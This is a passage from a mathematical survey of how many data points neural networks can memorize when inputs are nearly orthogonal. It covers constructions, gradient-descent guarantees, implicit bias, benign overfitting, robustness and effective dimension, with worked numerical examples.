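w = the sum of ±xᵢ over the points with label 1, with a random sign for each

For points of length 1, the output is 1 or −1 plus noise at a point with label 1, and noise alone at a point with label 0. The noise is a sum of cosines with random signs, which mostly cancel whatever the labels are. The label can therefore be recovered from the absolute value of the output. This takes two threshold neurons, one that fires where ⟨w, x⟩ > ½ and one that fires where ⟨w, x⟩ < −½. Vershynin calls this pair a mirror perceptron.

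With 400 points in dimension 10,000, half of them labeled 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √(200/10,000), or about 0.14. One draw of the signs classifies all 400 points correctly with a probability of almost 90 percent, and if it fails, we can draw again. Under adversarial labels, the plain sum rule already breaks down at about 125 points.

The general result covers any labeling in which at most a constant times 1/(γ² ln n) points have label 1. For Gaussian points, this allows d points with label 1, up to logarithmic factors. The result also guarantees that, for points of length at least ½, the output is at most 1/16 in absolute value when the label is 0 and at least 3/16 when the label is 1.

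To fit more points, Vershynin divides those with label 1 into batches and gives each batch its own pair of neurons, with w built from that batch only. All other points count as label 0 for that pair. A point then activates at least one neuron in the layer exactly when its label is 1, and r neurons can fit about rd points, again up to logarithmic factors.

The logarithms matter in practice. With 100,000 points in dimension 1,000, a batch of ten points produces noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the threshold ½ is five standard deviations away. About 94 percent of the batches then work on the first draw of signs. Covering 50,000 points with label 1 takes 5,000 batches and 10,000 neurons, a hundred times as many as Baum's construction. But the weights are sums of ten points, and no hyperplane has to pass exactly through any data point.

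In Vershynin's full theorem, two earlier layers of rarely firing neurons make the points nearly orthogonal. These layers are unnecessary if the inputs are already nearly orthogonal.

### Fewer neurons with more layers

When d is small, n/d is large. Baum suggested in 1988 that a network with two hidden layers might need only about √n threshold neurons for suitable inputs, while still using about n weights. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, proved a result of this kind for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, and Vershynin's theorem is another, for deep threshold networks. For 100,000 points, √n is about 316, which is smaller than n/d only if d is below about 316.

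Threshold neurons make depth harder to use, because later layers cannot distinguish two points that get the same pattern of zeros and ones from the first layer. The alternating points on the curve therefore need about n/d neurons in the first layer of a threshold network, however many layers follow. Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2021) note in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* that the points in Baum's own example of this kind are very crowded, with a smallest distance of order 1/n between two points if the longest has length 1.

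For points at least δ apart, in distance or in angle, the first layer needs only about (ln n)/δ random neurons. Each neuron separates a nearly perpendicular pair with probability about ½, so for 100,000 Gaussian points in dimension 1,000, 40 neurons give every point a different output pattern with probability above 99 percent. Later layers turn these patterns into labels. The whole network has about 1/δ + √n neurons and d/δ + n weights, up to logarithmic factors, while Vershynin's bound grows exponentially in 1/δ².

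### Fewer parameters than labels

All the networks so far have at least about n weights. In 1997 Eduardo Sontag proved that a network with far fewer weights and the usual activation functions cannot fit every set of n points. Well-separated points can be fit with fewer weights, which his proof does not rule out.

*Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to prove that a network can fit n points with fewer than n parameters. Its networks need about n^(2/3) parameters when the dimension and the number of classes stay fixed, and they can be only three neurons wide if they are deep. The number of parameters depends on the distances between points only through the logarithm of the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest. For nearly orthogonal points of equal length, this ratio is close to 1, its smallest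 possible value. If the points have length 1 and all absolute cosines are at most 0.2, all distances lie between 1.26 and 1.55, a ratio of about 1.2. Park, Lee and colleagues calculate that 0.7 million parameters are enough to classify the one million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes without error.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, lowered the number of weights to about √n, up to logarithmic factors, plus the d weights that any network needs to read its input. Their network first projects the points onto a line, with gaps of at least 2 between them, and divides the line into about √n intervals of about √n points each. For each interval, it stores two very long whole numbers as weights, one whose digits list the positions of the points and one whose digits list their labels. A deep stack of narrow layers then extracts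 the digits piece by piece, finds the position that matches the input and outputs the corresponding label.

So the labels are stored in the digits of the weights, and each weight needs about √n binary digits. This precision is unavoidable because a network with a fixed layout and p weights of B bits each has at most 2^(pB) settings, and so can produce at most that many labelings. Fitting all 2ⁿ labelings therefore requires pB ≥ n, a count that already appears in Baum's paper. With 32-bit weights, 100,000 labels take at least 3,125 weights. Even with unlimited precision, a ReLU network needs at least about √n parameters.

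Depth is also essential. A ReLU network with a fixed number of layers needs at least about n/ln n parameters. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, worked out the trade-off for points in a unit ball of fixed dimension. If the smallest distance between points shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n, suitable networks of width k and depth L can fit them when

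k²L² is of order n

A network four times as deep can therefore be a quarter as wide, with about a quarter of the parameters. They show that this is the best possible order up to logarithms. The saving disappears when the distances are exponentially small in n, because k²L, and hence the number of parameters, must then be of order n. Arbitrary real labels always require about n parameters.

None of these bounds depends on structure in the labels. In *Memorization With Neural Nets*, Dirksen, Finke and Genzel replace the number of points with the number of balls needed to cover each class without coming too close to the other. Two compact groups of points can be covered by a few balls however many points they contain, and the algorithm builds a network whose size depends on the balls and their geometry but not on n. Gaussian points with random labels are about the worst case for this method.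 The points are all almost equally far apart, so a ball large enough to contain two of them usually reaches the other class too, and almost every point needs its own ball.

### Fitting labels and storing inputs

A network that labels every training point correctly doesn't necessarily contain the points. The 100,000 points in dimension 1,000 consist of 100 million numbers, but a network of 100 neurons has only about 100,000 weights.

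Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, studied when someone who has the trained weights can recover the training inputs. Their main model is a layer of p random neurons in which gradient descent trains only the output weights. The trained weight vector is a combination of the feature vectors of the n training points. To recover the points, they use gradient descent to search for n inputs whose feature vectors can be combined to give the trained weight vector.

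They trained this model on 100 pictures of frogs and trucks from CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072. The model fitted all the labels once p exceeded n = 100. The reconstruction error dropped only when p reached the order of dn, about 300,000. With ten times that many neurons, all 100 recovered pictures closely resembled the originals. The method also worked on two-layer networks with both layers trained and on deep residual networks.

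Their theorem assumes inputs of length √d with light tails, n at most of order d, and p much larger than dn log²d. If the candidates' feature vectors also span those of the training points, then every candidate is close to a training point, which is why the candidates can't be mixtures of several.

The nonlinear part of the features depends on third and higher powers of the cosines between a candidate and the training points. When the candidate's feature vector is written as a linear combination of the training points' feature vectors, the squared coefficients sum to about 1. If every cosine were well below 1 in absolute value, its higher powers would be too small for this, so one cosine must be close to 1 in absolute value. The argument fails for linear features, because normalized sums of pairs of training points would also have squared coefficients that sum to about 1.

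The theorem leaves open whether two candidates might converge to the same training point. Iurada and colleagues rule this out only for n = 2. Some activations also lose the sign of the inputs, and with ReLU the search sometimes returned the negative of an image.

The same threshold applies to smooth fits. Earlier work shows that a network needs on the order of dn parameters to fit n labels without its output changing abruptly between nearby inputs. For 100,000 points in dimension 1,000, a two-layer network has that many parameters when it has about 100,000 neurons, one per training point.

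## What gradient descent does with nearly orthogonal inputs

A network with about n/d neurons can fit n points, but the constructions that prove this choose the neurons' weights to suit the data. Gradient descent starts from weights chosen without regard to the data and improves them step by step, so it could get stuck before it fits every label. For Gaussian points with random labels, Daniely proved that a single step is enough, even for a network close to the minimum size.

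### One step on a network of k neurons

Daniely's network computes

f(x) = (a₁ψ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + aₖψ(⟨wₖ, x⟩)) / √k

The multipliers aⱼ are +1 or −1 in roughly equal numbers, and only the weight vectors change during training. These start out perpendicular to one another with length 1, so k can be at most d. The loss at a point with label y is the larger of 0 and ln d − y f(x), and it vanishes once the output has the right sign and a size of at least ln d. The theorem states that, with probability 1 − o(1), one gradient step gives all n points an output of the right sign and of order ln d if

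n ≤ dk / ln⁴d and k ≥ ln⁴d

Take the absolute value as the activation ψ. Before the step, every output is at most of order √(ln d), which is below ln d when d is large. All the points therefore have a positive loss, and the gradient gives them equal weight. With Daniely's step size, the step adds to wⱼ the vector

(ln d / (d√k)) · aⱼ · (the sum of yᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ over all points i)

where sᵢⱼ is the sign of ⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩. This is the sum rule, except that each neuron first flips the labels of the points on its negative side.

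To first order, the term for point i changes the output at xₙ by

(ln d / (dk)) · yᵢ⟨xᵢ, xₙ⟩ · (the sum of sᵢⱼsₙⱼ over all neurons j)

For i = n, the inner product is about d and the sum is k, so the point's own term moves its output by about yₙ ln d, in the right direction. For any other point, the inner product is of order √d and the k signs mostly cancel, leaving a sum of order √k. Because the labels are random, these n − 1 terms also mostly cancel, and together they contribute about ln d · √(n/(dk)).

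The signal-to-noise ratio is √(dk/n) for k neurons, compared with √(d/n) for a single weight vector with the sum rule. The k neurons therefore have the same ratio as one sum rule in dimension dk. With 10,000 points in dimension 10,000, one neuron has as much noise as signal, while 100 neurons have ten times as much signal as noise.

### Leaving one point out

The first-order estimate ignores that neurons may change sides during the step. Daniely's proof handles this by removing one point, say xₙ, and computing the step from the other n − 1 points.

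The weights after this reduced step don't depend on xₙ, so xₙ is still a Gaussian vector when the new weights are fixed. Daniely shows that the new weight matrix stretches no vector by more than a factor of 3. The output therefore changes at a bounded rate as the input moves, and a function of a Gaussian vector with this property is rarely far from its mean. The mean is bounded because the multipliers nearly balance and the weight vectors still have almost equal lengths. So the output at xₙ is at most of order √(ln d), except with a probability much smaller than 1/n.

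Restoring the update from xₙ changes each ⟨wⱼ, xₙ⟩ by about ln d/√k, which is at most 1/ln d because k ≥ ln⁴d. The updates from the other points change ⟨wⱼ, xₙ⟩ by a random amount with standard deviation about ln d · √(n/(dk)), which is also at most 1/ln d because n ≤ dk/ln⁴d. Before the step, ⟨wⱼ, xₙ⟩ was standard normal, so nearly all neurons keep xₙ on the same side. Their changes then add up to yₙ ln d, as in the estimate.

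For large d, ln d is larger than any fixed constant times √(ln d), so the output at xₙ has the right sign. The same argument works for every point, and by the union bound the result holds for all n points at once.

The theorem allows n to exceed d once k exceeds ln⁴d, and since k can be as large as d, n can grow almost as fast as d². The logarithmic factor is large at ordinary sizes, though. No k satisfies ln⁴d ≤ k ≤ d until d is about 5,500. In dimension 10,000 the theorem requires at least 7,200 neurons, and with 10,000 neurons it covers about 13,900 points. In dimension one million, it covers about 27 million points with a million neurons.

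### Why the theorem excludes the ReLU

Daniely's argument requires Gaussian points, random labels, perpendicular starting weights and an activation whose slope averages to zero over a standard normal input. The absolute value qualifies because its slope is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The ReLU does not qualify because its slope is 0 or 1, with mean ½.

The ReLU is half the identity plus half the absolute value, since max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2. The identity half gives all neurons the same linear component, so their noise no longer averages out. In the first-order estimate, each point activates about half of the neurons, and two different points both activate about a quarter of them. The ratio of noise to signal is therefore about ½√(n/d), however many neurons there are, so one gradient step fits every point only when n is well below d.

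Adversarial labels would lower the limit on n from order dk, up to logarithms, to order √(dk), just as they lower the sum rule's limit from order d to order √d.

Further steps can correct the linear noise. Daniely's earlier theorem in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* covers the ReLU and most other nonlinear activations. The data are random points on the unit sphere with random labels, and training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random subset of them. The number of points n can be d^c for any fixed c > 1. With about n/d neurons, up to logarithmic factors, the network classifies a fraction 1 − ε of the points correctly after about n/ε² steps.

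For 100,000 points, getting 99 percent right takes about a billion steps, and getting all of them right takes about 10¹⁵, again ignoring logarithmic factors. But the network size was a major improvement over earlier bounds on the number of parameters, which Daniely lists as falling from about n²⁴ to n⁸, n⁶, n⁴ and finally n².

The result depends on an unusual starting point. The neurons come in pairs with identical weights and opposite multipliers, so the initial output is exactly zero. Because the multipliers are large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to produce the right outputs, and the neurons hardly change which points they are active on. Training reduces to fitting a linear classifier on the gradient features of the neural tangent kernel. The 2020 theorem avoids this by starting from ordinary orthogonal weights.

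Training can also fit more than d points when they are not nearly orthogonal. Ge, Wang and Zhao (2019), in *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently*, use the activation t² and 2d + 2 neurons, half with multiplier +1 and half with −1. Their theorem covers arbitrary labels on up to d(d + 1)/2 points, as long as the vectors listing each point's products of two coordinates are linearly independent. Random points satisfy this condition with probability 1, however close together they are.

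The proof rules out bad stopping points. There are d + 1 neurons with multiplier +1, so their weight vectors are linearly dependent, and we can move all these vectors along any one direction z by amounts that leave every output unchanged to first order. To second order, the output at x rises in proportion to ⟨z, x⟩². Moving the weight vectors of the neurons with multiplier −1 in the same way can lower it.

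One of these moves reduces the loss unless, for every z, the errors weighted by ⟨z, xᵢ⟩² sum to zero. By linear independence, this happens only when every error is zero. Gradient descent therefore reaches a near-perfect fit when it includes a small penalty on large weights and occasional random nudges to push it off saddle points.

### The solution on exactly perpendicular points

When many networks fit the data, the training method determines which one we get. Researchers call the method's preference its implicit bias. For a linear classifier trained from zero weights on the squared error, gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution. For a ReLU network, perpendicular inputs are the easiest case to analyse.

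In *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks*, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They trained both layers on the squared error, starting from very small weights. The loss goes to zero, and the network approaches the fit with the smallest variation norm, which is the sum of |a|‖w‖ over the neurons.

For perpendicular points of length 1 with labels ±1, the fit with the smallest variation norm has two neurons. One points along the sum of the points labelled +1, and the other, with a negative multiplier, points along the sum of the points labelled −1. Each neuron outputs zero on the other's points. If each label has n/2 points, the variation norm is 2√(n/2), which is about 14 for n = 100, compared with 100 for a network with a separate neuron for each point.

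However, the theorem assumes that some neurons start out active on all the points they need. Under gradient flow on perpendicular inputs, a neuron that is inactive at a point stays inactive there, because only that point's gradient could activate it, and that gradient is zero while the neuron is inactive. A random neuron is active on each point with probability ½. If 50 of 100 points are positive, we would need about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, random neurons to expect one that starts active on all 50.

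Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, worked out what happens with far fewer neurons. If the starting weights are tiny, the loss stays on a plateau for a long time, drops sharply, and then reaches another plateau. During a plateau, each small neuron turns towards a sum of data points, each multiplied by the absolute value of its label. The sum includes only the unfitted points whose labels match the neuron's sign and on which the neuron started active. The neuron grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the length of that sum. The first neuron to reach an appreciable size then fits all of its points at once.

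When researchers trained six neurons on 64 perpendicular points in dimension 64, the loss dropped at the times their algorithm had predicted without training the network.

The trained weights have a squared length of order √n, within a constant factor of the minimum. As a rough estimate, if each new neuron fits half of the remaining points whose labels match its sign, successive contributions shrink by a factor of √2 and add up to about 1 + √2 ≈ 2.4 times the minimum. So small networks largely keep the bias towards short weights, although they don't reach the exact minimum-norm solution. This result requires perpendicular points, so n can't exceed d.

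### Nearly perpendicular points: convergence

When the inner products are small but not zero, the other points can push a neuron's output down at xᵢ and switch it off. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, found a condition that prevents this. For labels of ±1, the Gram matrix with its diagonal set to zero must have all its eigenvalues smaller in absolute value than 1/√n times the smallest squared length of a point.

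The condition comes from comparing xᵢ's own push with the push from the other points. When all the neurons that could fit xᵢ are close to switching off there, the error at xᵢ is at least 1 in size, so its own push is at least the squared length of xᵢ. The errors at all n points form a vector of length about √n at the start, so the push from the other points, which comes from the off-diagonal part of the Gram matrix, is at most √n times that part's largest eigenvalue. The condition ensures that xᵢ's own push is larger.

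The theorem also requires each point to begin with an active neuron whose multiplier has the right sign. A random neuron satisfies this for a given point with probability ¼, so the probability that some point has no such neuron among k is at most n(¾)ᵏ. With 4 ln(n/δ) neurons, this probability is at most δ. For 1,000 points and δ = 1 percent, that is 46 neurons. Dana and colleagues also assume that each multiplier is initially at least as large in absolute value as the length of its weight vector, so that it never changes sign. PyTorch's default starting weights don't satisfy this assumption.

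For Gaussian points, the largest eigenvalue of the off-diagonal part of G/d is about 2√(n/d) when n is far below d. The condition becomes 2√(n/d) < 1/√n, or n < √d/2, which limits n to about 50 points in dimension 10,000 and 5 points in dimension 100.

Their experiments went much further. They trained 500 networks in dimension d = 100 on n random points, with n between 2,500 and 3,500 and width proportional to ln n. Training almost always reached zero loss for n up to 2,900 and almost never did for n above 3,100. The threshold grew in proportion to d. No hyperplane could separate random labels at 29 points per dimension, so the fit depended on the network's nonlinearity.

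### Nearly perpendicular points: the solution

*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes gradient descent with finite steps, mostly on networks of one or two ReLU neurons. For isotropic data, which vary equally in all directions, the analysis requires d to be at least a constant times n². It also assumes small initial weights that make every neuron active on every point.

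After one step, the set of points that activate each neuron stops changing. In the two-neuron network, the positive neuron fits the points with positive labels exactly and is inactive on the rest, and the negative neuron does the reverse. From then on, training each neuron is an ordinary linear regression on its own points. Its final weights are at a distance of order √(n/d) from the minimum-norm solution.

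This gap comes from the first step. At the start, the positive neuron is active on the points with negative labels too, so the step subtracts each of them, scaled by a factor of order 1/d, from its weights. The neuron then becomes inactive on these points, so later steps don't remove the subtracted terms. A sum of n/2 Gaussian vectors has length about √(nd/2), so the remainder has length of order √(n/d). Perpendicular points would leave the same remainder after a step of this size. With infinitely small steps, the neuron's preactivation at such a point would stop at zero instead of falling below it.

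Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close in high dimension, and the distance between them does go to zero as d grows. But for labels of ±1, the minimum-norm weights also have a length of order √(n/d), and the distance doesn't shrink relative to that length as d grows.

No comparable description exists for arbitrary data. Lai and colleagues cite a result that if a single ReLU neuron reaches a perfect fit, its weights end at most twice as far from their starting point as the closest perfect fit is.

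Classification behaves differently, because the usual logistic loss never reaches zero and the weights grow forever. Only their direction settles. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, analysed this direction for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope s between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. They train only the hidden weights. For points of equal length, their condition is

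nγ ≤ s³/3

Once gradient flow classifies every training point correctly with a small enough loss, the direction of the weights converges to that of the smallest-norm weights for which y f(x) is at least 1 at every training point. Under the condition, this optimum is unique. All its neurons with a positive multiplier are identical, as are all those with a negative one. Every training point lies on the margin, and the decision boundary is a hyperplane. With equal numbers of positive and negative neurons and s = ½, the hyperplane's margin is at least 75 percent of the largest any hyperplane can achieve.

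Gradient descent moves towards this structure quickly. The stable rank of a weight matrix measures how many directions the matrix effectively uses. With a smoothed activation and small starting weights, one step reduces it to a constant. Frei and colleagues also trained 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, whose images are far from nearly orthogonal. The stable rank never fell below 74 with the default starting weights, but it dropped to 3.25 with smaller ones.

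For Gaussian points, the condition requires n to be at most of order √(d/ln n). Because of the constants, it typically holds for only about three points when s = ½ and the dimension is 10,000.

### Between √d and dk

The table compares the theorems for Gaussian or similar random points. The last column uses labels of ±1 and omits the results with unspecified constants.

| Result | Labels | Points allowed | d = 10,000 |
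|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues, final direction, leaky ReLU | any | order √(d/ln n) | about 3 (s = ½) |
| Dana and colleagues, convergence, ReLU | any | order √d | about 50 |
| Lai and colleagues, final weights, ReLU | any | order √d | – |
| Daniely, one step, absolute value | random | dk/ln⁴d | 13,900 (k = 10,000) |
| Daniely, stochastic gradient descent, ReLU and others | random | dk, up to logarithms | – |
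| Ge and colleagues, activation t² | any | d(d + 1)/2 | 50 million (k = 20,002) |

The first three theorems cover training to its end and hold for any labels. They bound the combined effect of the other n − 1 points by its worst case, in which no terms cancel, as for the sum rule with adversarial labels.

Daniely's one-step proof uses cancellation to handle more than d points, but it relies on the starting weights being independent of the data. After the first step, the weights depend on every point and every label, so the errors that determine the second step are no longer independent random signs. A network trained without one of the points is still independent of that point, but it can diverge from the original network over many steps, and a proof would have to bound the difference. The stochastic gradient result avoids this difficulty by keeping the neurons' weights close to their starting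 values.

Experiments by Dana and colleagues suggest that the √d limit on the number of points comes from the proofs rather than from training. In dimension 100, their theorem covers about five points, but their networks fitted 2,900. They consider a proof for n proportional to d the most important next step.

### When fitting wrong labels does little harm

Benign overfitting happens when a network fits some wrong training labels and still does well on new points. Near-orthogonality gives a simple explanation for it.

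Suppose points with label +1 are μ plus standard Gaussian noise, and points with label −1 are −μ plus the same kind of noise. We apply the sum rule to 100 such training points in dimension one million, where μ has length 30 and ten of the labels have been flipped.

At a training point, the point's own term is about 1,000,000. If its label is wrong, the other points' terms shift the output in the opposite direction by only about 73,000, with noise of about 10,000. The rule therefore reproduces all 100 labels, including the ten wrong ones.

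The output at a new point contains no term from the point itself. With 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, the signal is 80 × 30² = 72,000 and the noise is about 10,000, so the rule is almost never wrong on new points. A wrong label strongly affects the output at its own training point but has very little effect elsewhere.

With a μ of length 5, the rule still fits all the training labels, but the signal falls to 2,000 and the rule misclassifies about 42 percent of new points. So memorizing every training label can be harmless or can greatly reduce accuracy on new points, depending on the distance between the classes. In general, the signal exceeds the noise at new points when n‖μ‖⁴ is well above d, and the rule fits wrong labels when n‖μ‖² is well below d. Both conditions can hold only if n is smaller than d.

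Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* that gradient flow on nearly orthogonal data leads to something close to the sum rule. The linear classifier and the leaky ReLU network it approaches both behave like an average of the training points, each multiplied by its label, with slightly unequal weights.

Near-orthogonality again requires a dimension of order n² or more. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) lowers this to order n by using the singular values of the whole noise matrix instead of bounding each pair of noise vectors. The paper still assumes linearly separable training data and leaves open what happens in lower dimensions. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks assumes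 a dimension well above the number of points. There is therefore little theory on noisy labels when n exceeds d.

### Small changes that flip the output

When the sum rule combines many nearly perpendicular points, a small shift in an input can change its prediction. For n perpendicular points of length √d, the rule's hyperplane lies at distance √(d/n) from each point. With 1,000 points in dimension 10,000, a shift of 3.2 is enough to reach the hyperplane, although the points have length 100 and are 141 apart. Moving any of the points that far along the rule's weight vector, against the point's label, takes it to the hyperplane.

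*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) uses the same direction to prove that two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly orthogonal points share this weakness. The proof requires n < d and covers only changes to the training points.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions. Their data form r clusters, each with a single label, and only the cluster centers have to be nearly orthogonal. The number of training points can be any fixed power of d, provided there are at least r ln²d of them. If gradient flow reaches a small loss, a network of any width classifies new points correctly. But when each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a single shift of order √(d/r), either added or subtracted, flips the output for nearly all inputs, and the same shift works for every network that training could reach.

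More robust networks exist. With 25 perpendicular centers of length 100 in dimension 10,000, a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the centers, each multiplied by its label, has its hyperplane at distance 20 from each center. Frei and colleagues give each cluster its own neuron, with weights 4μ/d and offset −2, where μ is now the center of that cluster. Only one neuron is active near each center, and changing the sign of the output there takes a shift of about 71, half the distance between two centers. Gradient flow does not find this solution because it is biased toward weights with small norm, and such weights combine all the clusters.

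Using as few neurons as possible also makes networks more sensitive to small changes in the input. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020) trained two-layer ReLU networks to fit random labels on Gaussian points of length about 1, then measured the steepest slope of the output at 1,000 fresh random points. The slope grew in proportion to √d with 10n/d neurons but stayed roughly constant with n neurons. At a slope of order √d, a shift of order 1/√d can change the output from +1 to −1. In dimension 10,000, that shift is about 1 percent of the input's length, up to a constant factor.

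## Inputs that are not standard Gaussian

Most of the calculations so far assume that the coordinates are independent standard normal variables. Photographs and text embeddings don't fit this assumption because their coordinates depend on one another, some coordinates vary far more than others, and their averages are rarely zero. Some of the earlier results hold unchanged for such data, others hold with a smaller number in place of d, and a few fail.

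### Independent coordinates with other distributions

The calculation of the inner product's variance used only that the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the typical cosine is about 1/√d for any such coordinates. The probability of a large cosine depends on the tails of their distribution. For sub-Gaussian coordinates, Bernstein's inequality holds with a constant that depends on the distribution.

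The constant can noticeably change the largest cosine γ. Suppose each coordinate is 0 with probability 99 percent and otherwise 10 or −10. In dimension 10,000, a vector then has about 100 nonzero coordinates, and two vectors share about one nonzero position. The cosine still has a standard deviation of about 0.01. But among 1,000 such vectors, a few of the 499,500 pairs share six or seven positions with matching signs, so γ is roughly 0.07, compared with 0.05 for Gaussian vectors.

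### Uneven variances and the effective dimension

For points with mean zero, the covariance matrix Σ is the d by d table that holds the mean of xₐx_b in row a and column b. Its eigenvectors give a set of perpendicular axes along which the coordinates are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along those axes. Rotating the space to these axes leaves every inner product unchanged. The inner product of two independent points x and z then has one term for each axis, with mean 0 and variance λⱼ², so

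mean of ⟨x, z⟩² = λ₁² + … + λ_d²

mean of ‖x‖² = λ₁ + … + λ_d

If the lengths don't vary much, the typical cosine is the square root of the first number divided by the second. This equals 1/√d₂, where

d₂ = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

This is the effective dimension. When all the eigenvalues are equal, d₂ is d.

If the eigenvalues are 1/j for j from 1 to 10,000, their sum is 9.79 and the sum of their squares is 1.645, so d₂ is about 58. The typical cosine is 0.13, compared with 0.01 for standard Gaussian points in the same space.

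Many papers call d₂ the participation ratio. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) writes it as the squared mean of ⟨x, x⟩ divided by the mean of ⟨x, z⟩² over independent pairs, so it can be estimated without computing eigenvalues. The usual estimate uses the eigenvalues from a sample of n points and is biased, because it can never exceed n. For 1,000 standard Gaussian points in dimension 10,000, it is about 909 instead of 10,000. Averaging ⟨x, z⟩² over pairs of different points avoids most of this bias.

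The largest cosines depend on another number as well:

d∞ = (λ₁ + … + λ_d) / λ₁

This is the stable rank from the previous section, applied to the data instead of a weight matrix. *ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure* (2026) places it in a single family with d₂, whose members differ in how much weight they give to small eigenvalues. The value of d∞ always lies between √d₂ and d₂, and it is 9.8 in the example. If the coordinates along the eigenvectors are independent and sub-Gaussian, Bernstein's inequality becomes

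P(|⟨x, z⟩| ≥ ε(λ₁ + … + λ_d)) ≤ 2exp(−c · min(ε²d₂, εd∞))

A small d∞ makes large cosines more common because two points that both lie far out along the leading axis have a large inner product, whatever their other coordinates are.

When the variances are uneven, the training theorem of Lai and colleagues places its condition on d₂ instead of d. For labels of ±1, it also requires d∞ to be at least a constant times n^1.5. Even if both constants were 1, these conditions would allow only four points in the example.

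The sum rule also depends on the effective dimension. Its signal-to-noise ratio is about √(d₂/n) instead of √(d/n), so with random labels it misclassifies about 2 percent of its points when there are only 15 points, rather than 2,500.

Linear separability doesn't depend on the effective dimension, as long as the covariance Σ has no zero eigenvalues. A Gaussian point with covariance Σ is then a standard Gaussian point multiplied by an invertible matrix, so any weight vector for the standard points has a counterpart that gives the same outputs on the new ones. By Cover's theorem, a hyperplane can therefore still separate 20,000 randomly labelled points in the example with probability 1/2, although their typical cosine is 13 times larger than that of standard Gaussian points.

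### A shared mean

Suppose every point is the sum of a fixed vector μ of length L and its own random part of length s, and the random parts are nearly perpendicular to one another and to μ. Then every pair of points has a cosine of about

L² / (L² + s²)

This is ½ when L = s, in any dimension. With random labels, the shared part adds L² times the sum of the labels to every output of the sum rule. For 100 points, this is about 10L² in absolute value, five times the signal of 2L². Subtracting the shared part fixes this, as it did for the nearly parallel points earlier.

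In practice, people subtract the average of the sample, a step called centring. The average cosine after centring says very little, as *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) points out. The centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero. Expanding the square shows that for n vectors of equal length, the average cosine over all pairs is exactly

−1/(n − 1)

whatever their arrangement. Suppose half the points are at v and the other half at −v. Their average cosine is close to zero when n is large, yet every single pair has a cosine of 1 or −1. The average of the squared cosines, which is about 1/d₂, does detect this.

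### Clusters and near-duplicates

Centering doesn't help when the points form several clusters, each with its own center. Suppose the 16 points in a cluster have cosines of 0.5 with one another and are perpendicular to all other points. With random labels, the sum rule's output at each point has a signal of 1 and noise from the other 15 points with a standard deviation of 1.9. The rule misclassifies about 30 percent of these points, and adding dimensions doesn't lower that rate.

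For hyperplanes in general, the effect depends on whether similar points have the same label. In 1995, López, Schröder and Opper, in *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron*, calculated the capacity for points that come in pairs. Let R be the cosine between the two points of a pair after each has been multiplied by its label, so that R is positive for similar points with the same label and negative for similar points with opposite labels. Points from different pairs are independent. In high dimension, a separating hyperplane exists up to

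n/d = 1 / (¼ + arccos(R)/(2π))

For unrelated points, R is 0 and the ratio is 2, as in Cover's theorem. For exact duplicates with the same label, the ratio is 4, because fitting one point of a pair also fits the other. At a cosine of 0.9, it is 3.1 if the labels agree and 1.5 if they differ.

As R approaches −1, the ratio falls to 4/3. A hyperplane that separates two nearly identical points with opposite labels must pass between them, so its weight vector must be almost perpendicular to both points. The n/2 pairs therefore use up n/2 dimensions, leaving an ordinary problem with n/2 points in d − n/2 dimensions. Setting the ratio of points to dimensions in that problem to 2 gives n = 4d/3.

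If the labels are fair coin flips, R and −R are equally likely. The reciprocals of the capacities at R and −R average to ½, so the capacity is again 2. Near-duplicates therefore don't change how many randomly labelled points a hyperplane can separate, provided the points stay in general position.

The value 4/3 is consistent with Wagner and Welzl's theorem that coin-flip labels are the hardest to separate, because the theorem assumes independently drawn labelled points and the two points of a pair are dependent.

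Near-duplicates with opposite labels reduce the margin, which can't exceed half the distance between them. For 100 Gaussian points in dimension 10,000, the largest margin is about 9.95. Adding a near-copy of one point, with the opposite label and a cosine of 0.999 to the original, reduces it to at most about 2.2.

### Data on low-dimensional sets

Cover's count assumes general position, which fails when many points share a subspace. Suppose n points in the plane lie on the two coordinate axes, with some on each. The sign of a weight vector's first coordinate determines every label on the first axis, and the sign of its second coordinate determines every label on the second. So only 4 labelings are separable no matter how large n is, compared with 2n for points in general position.

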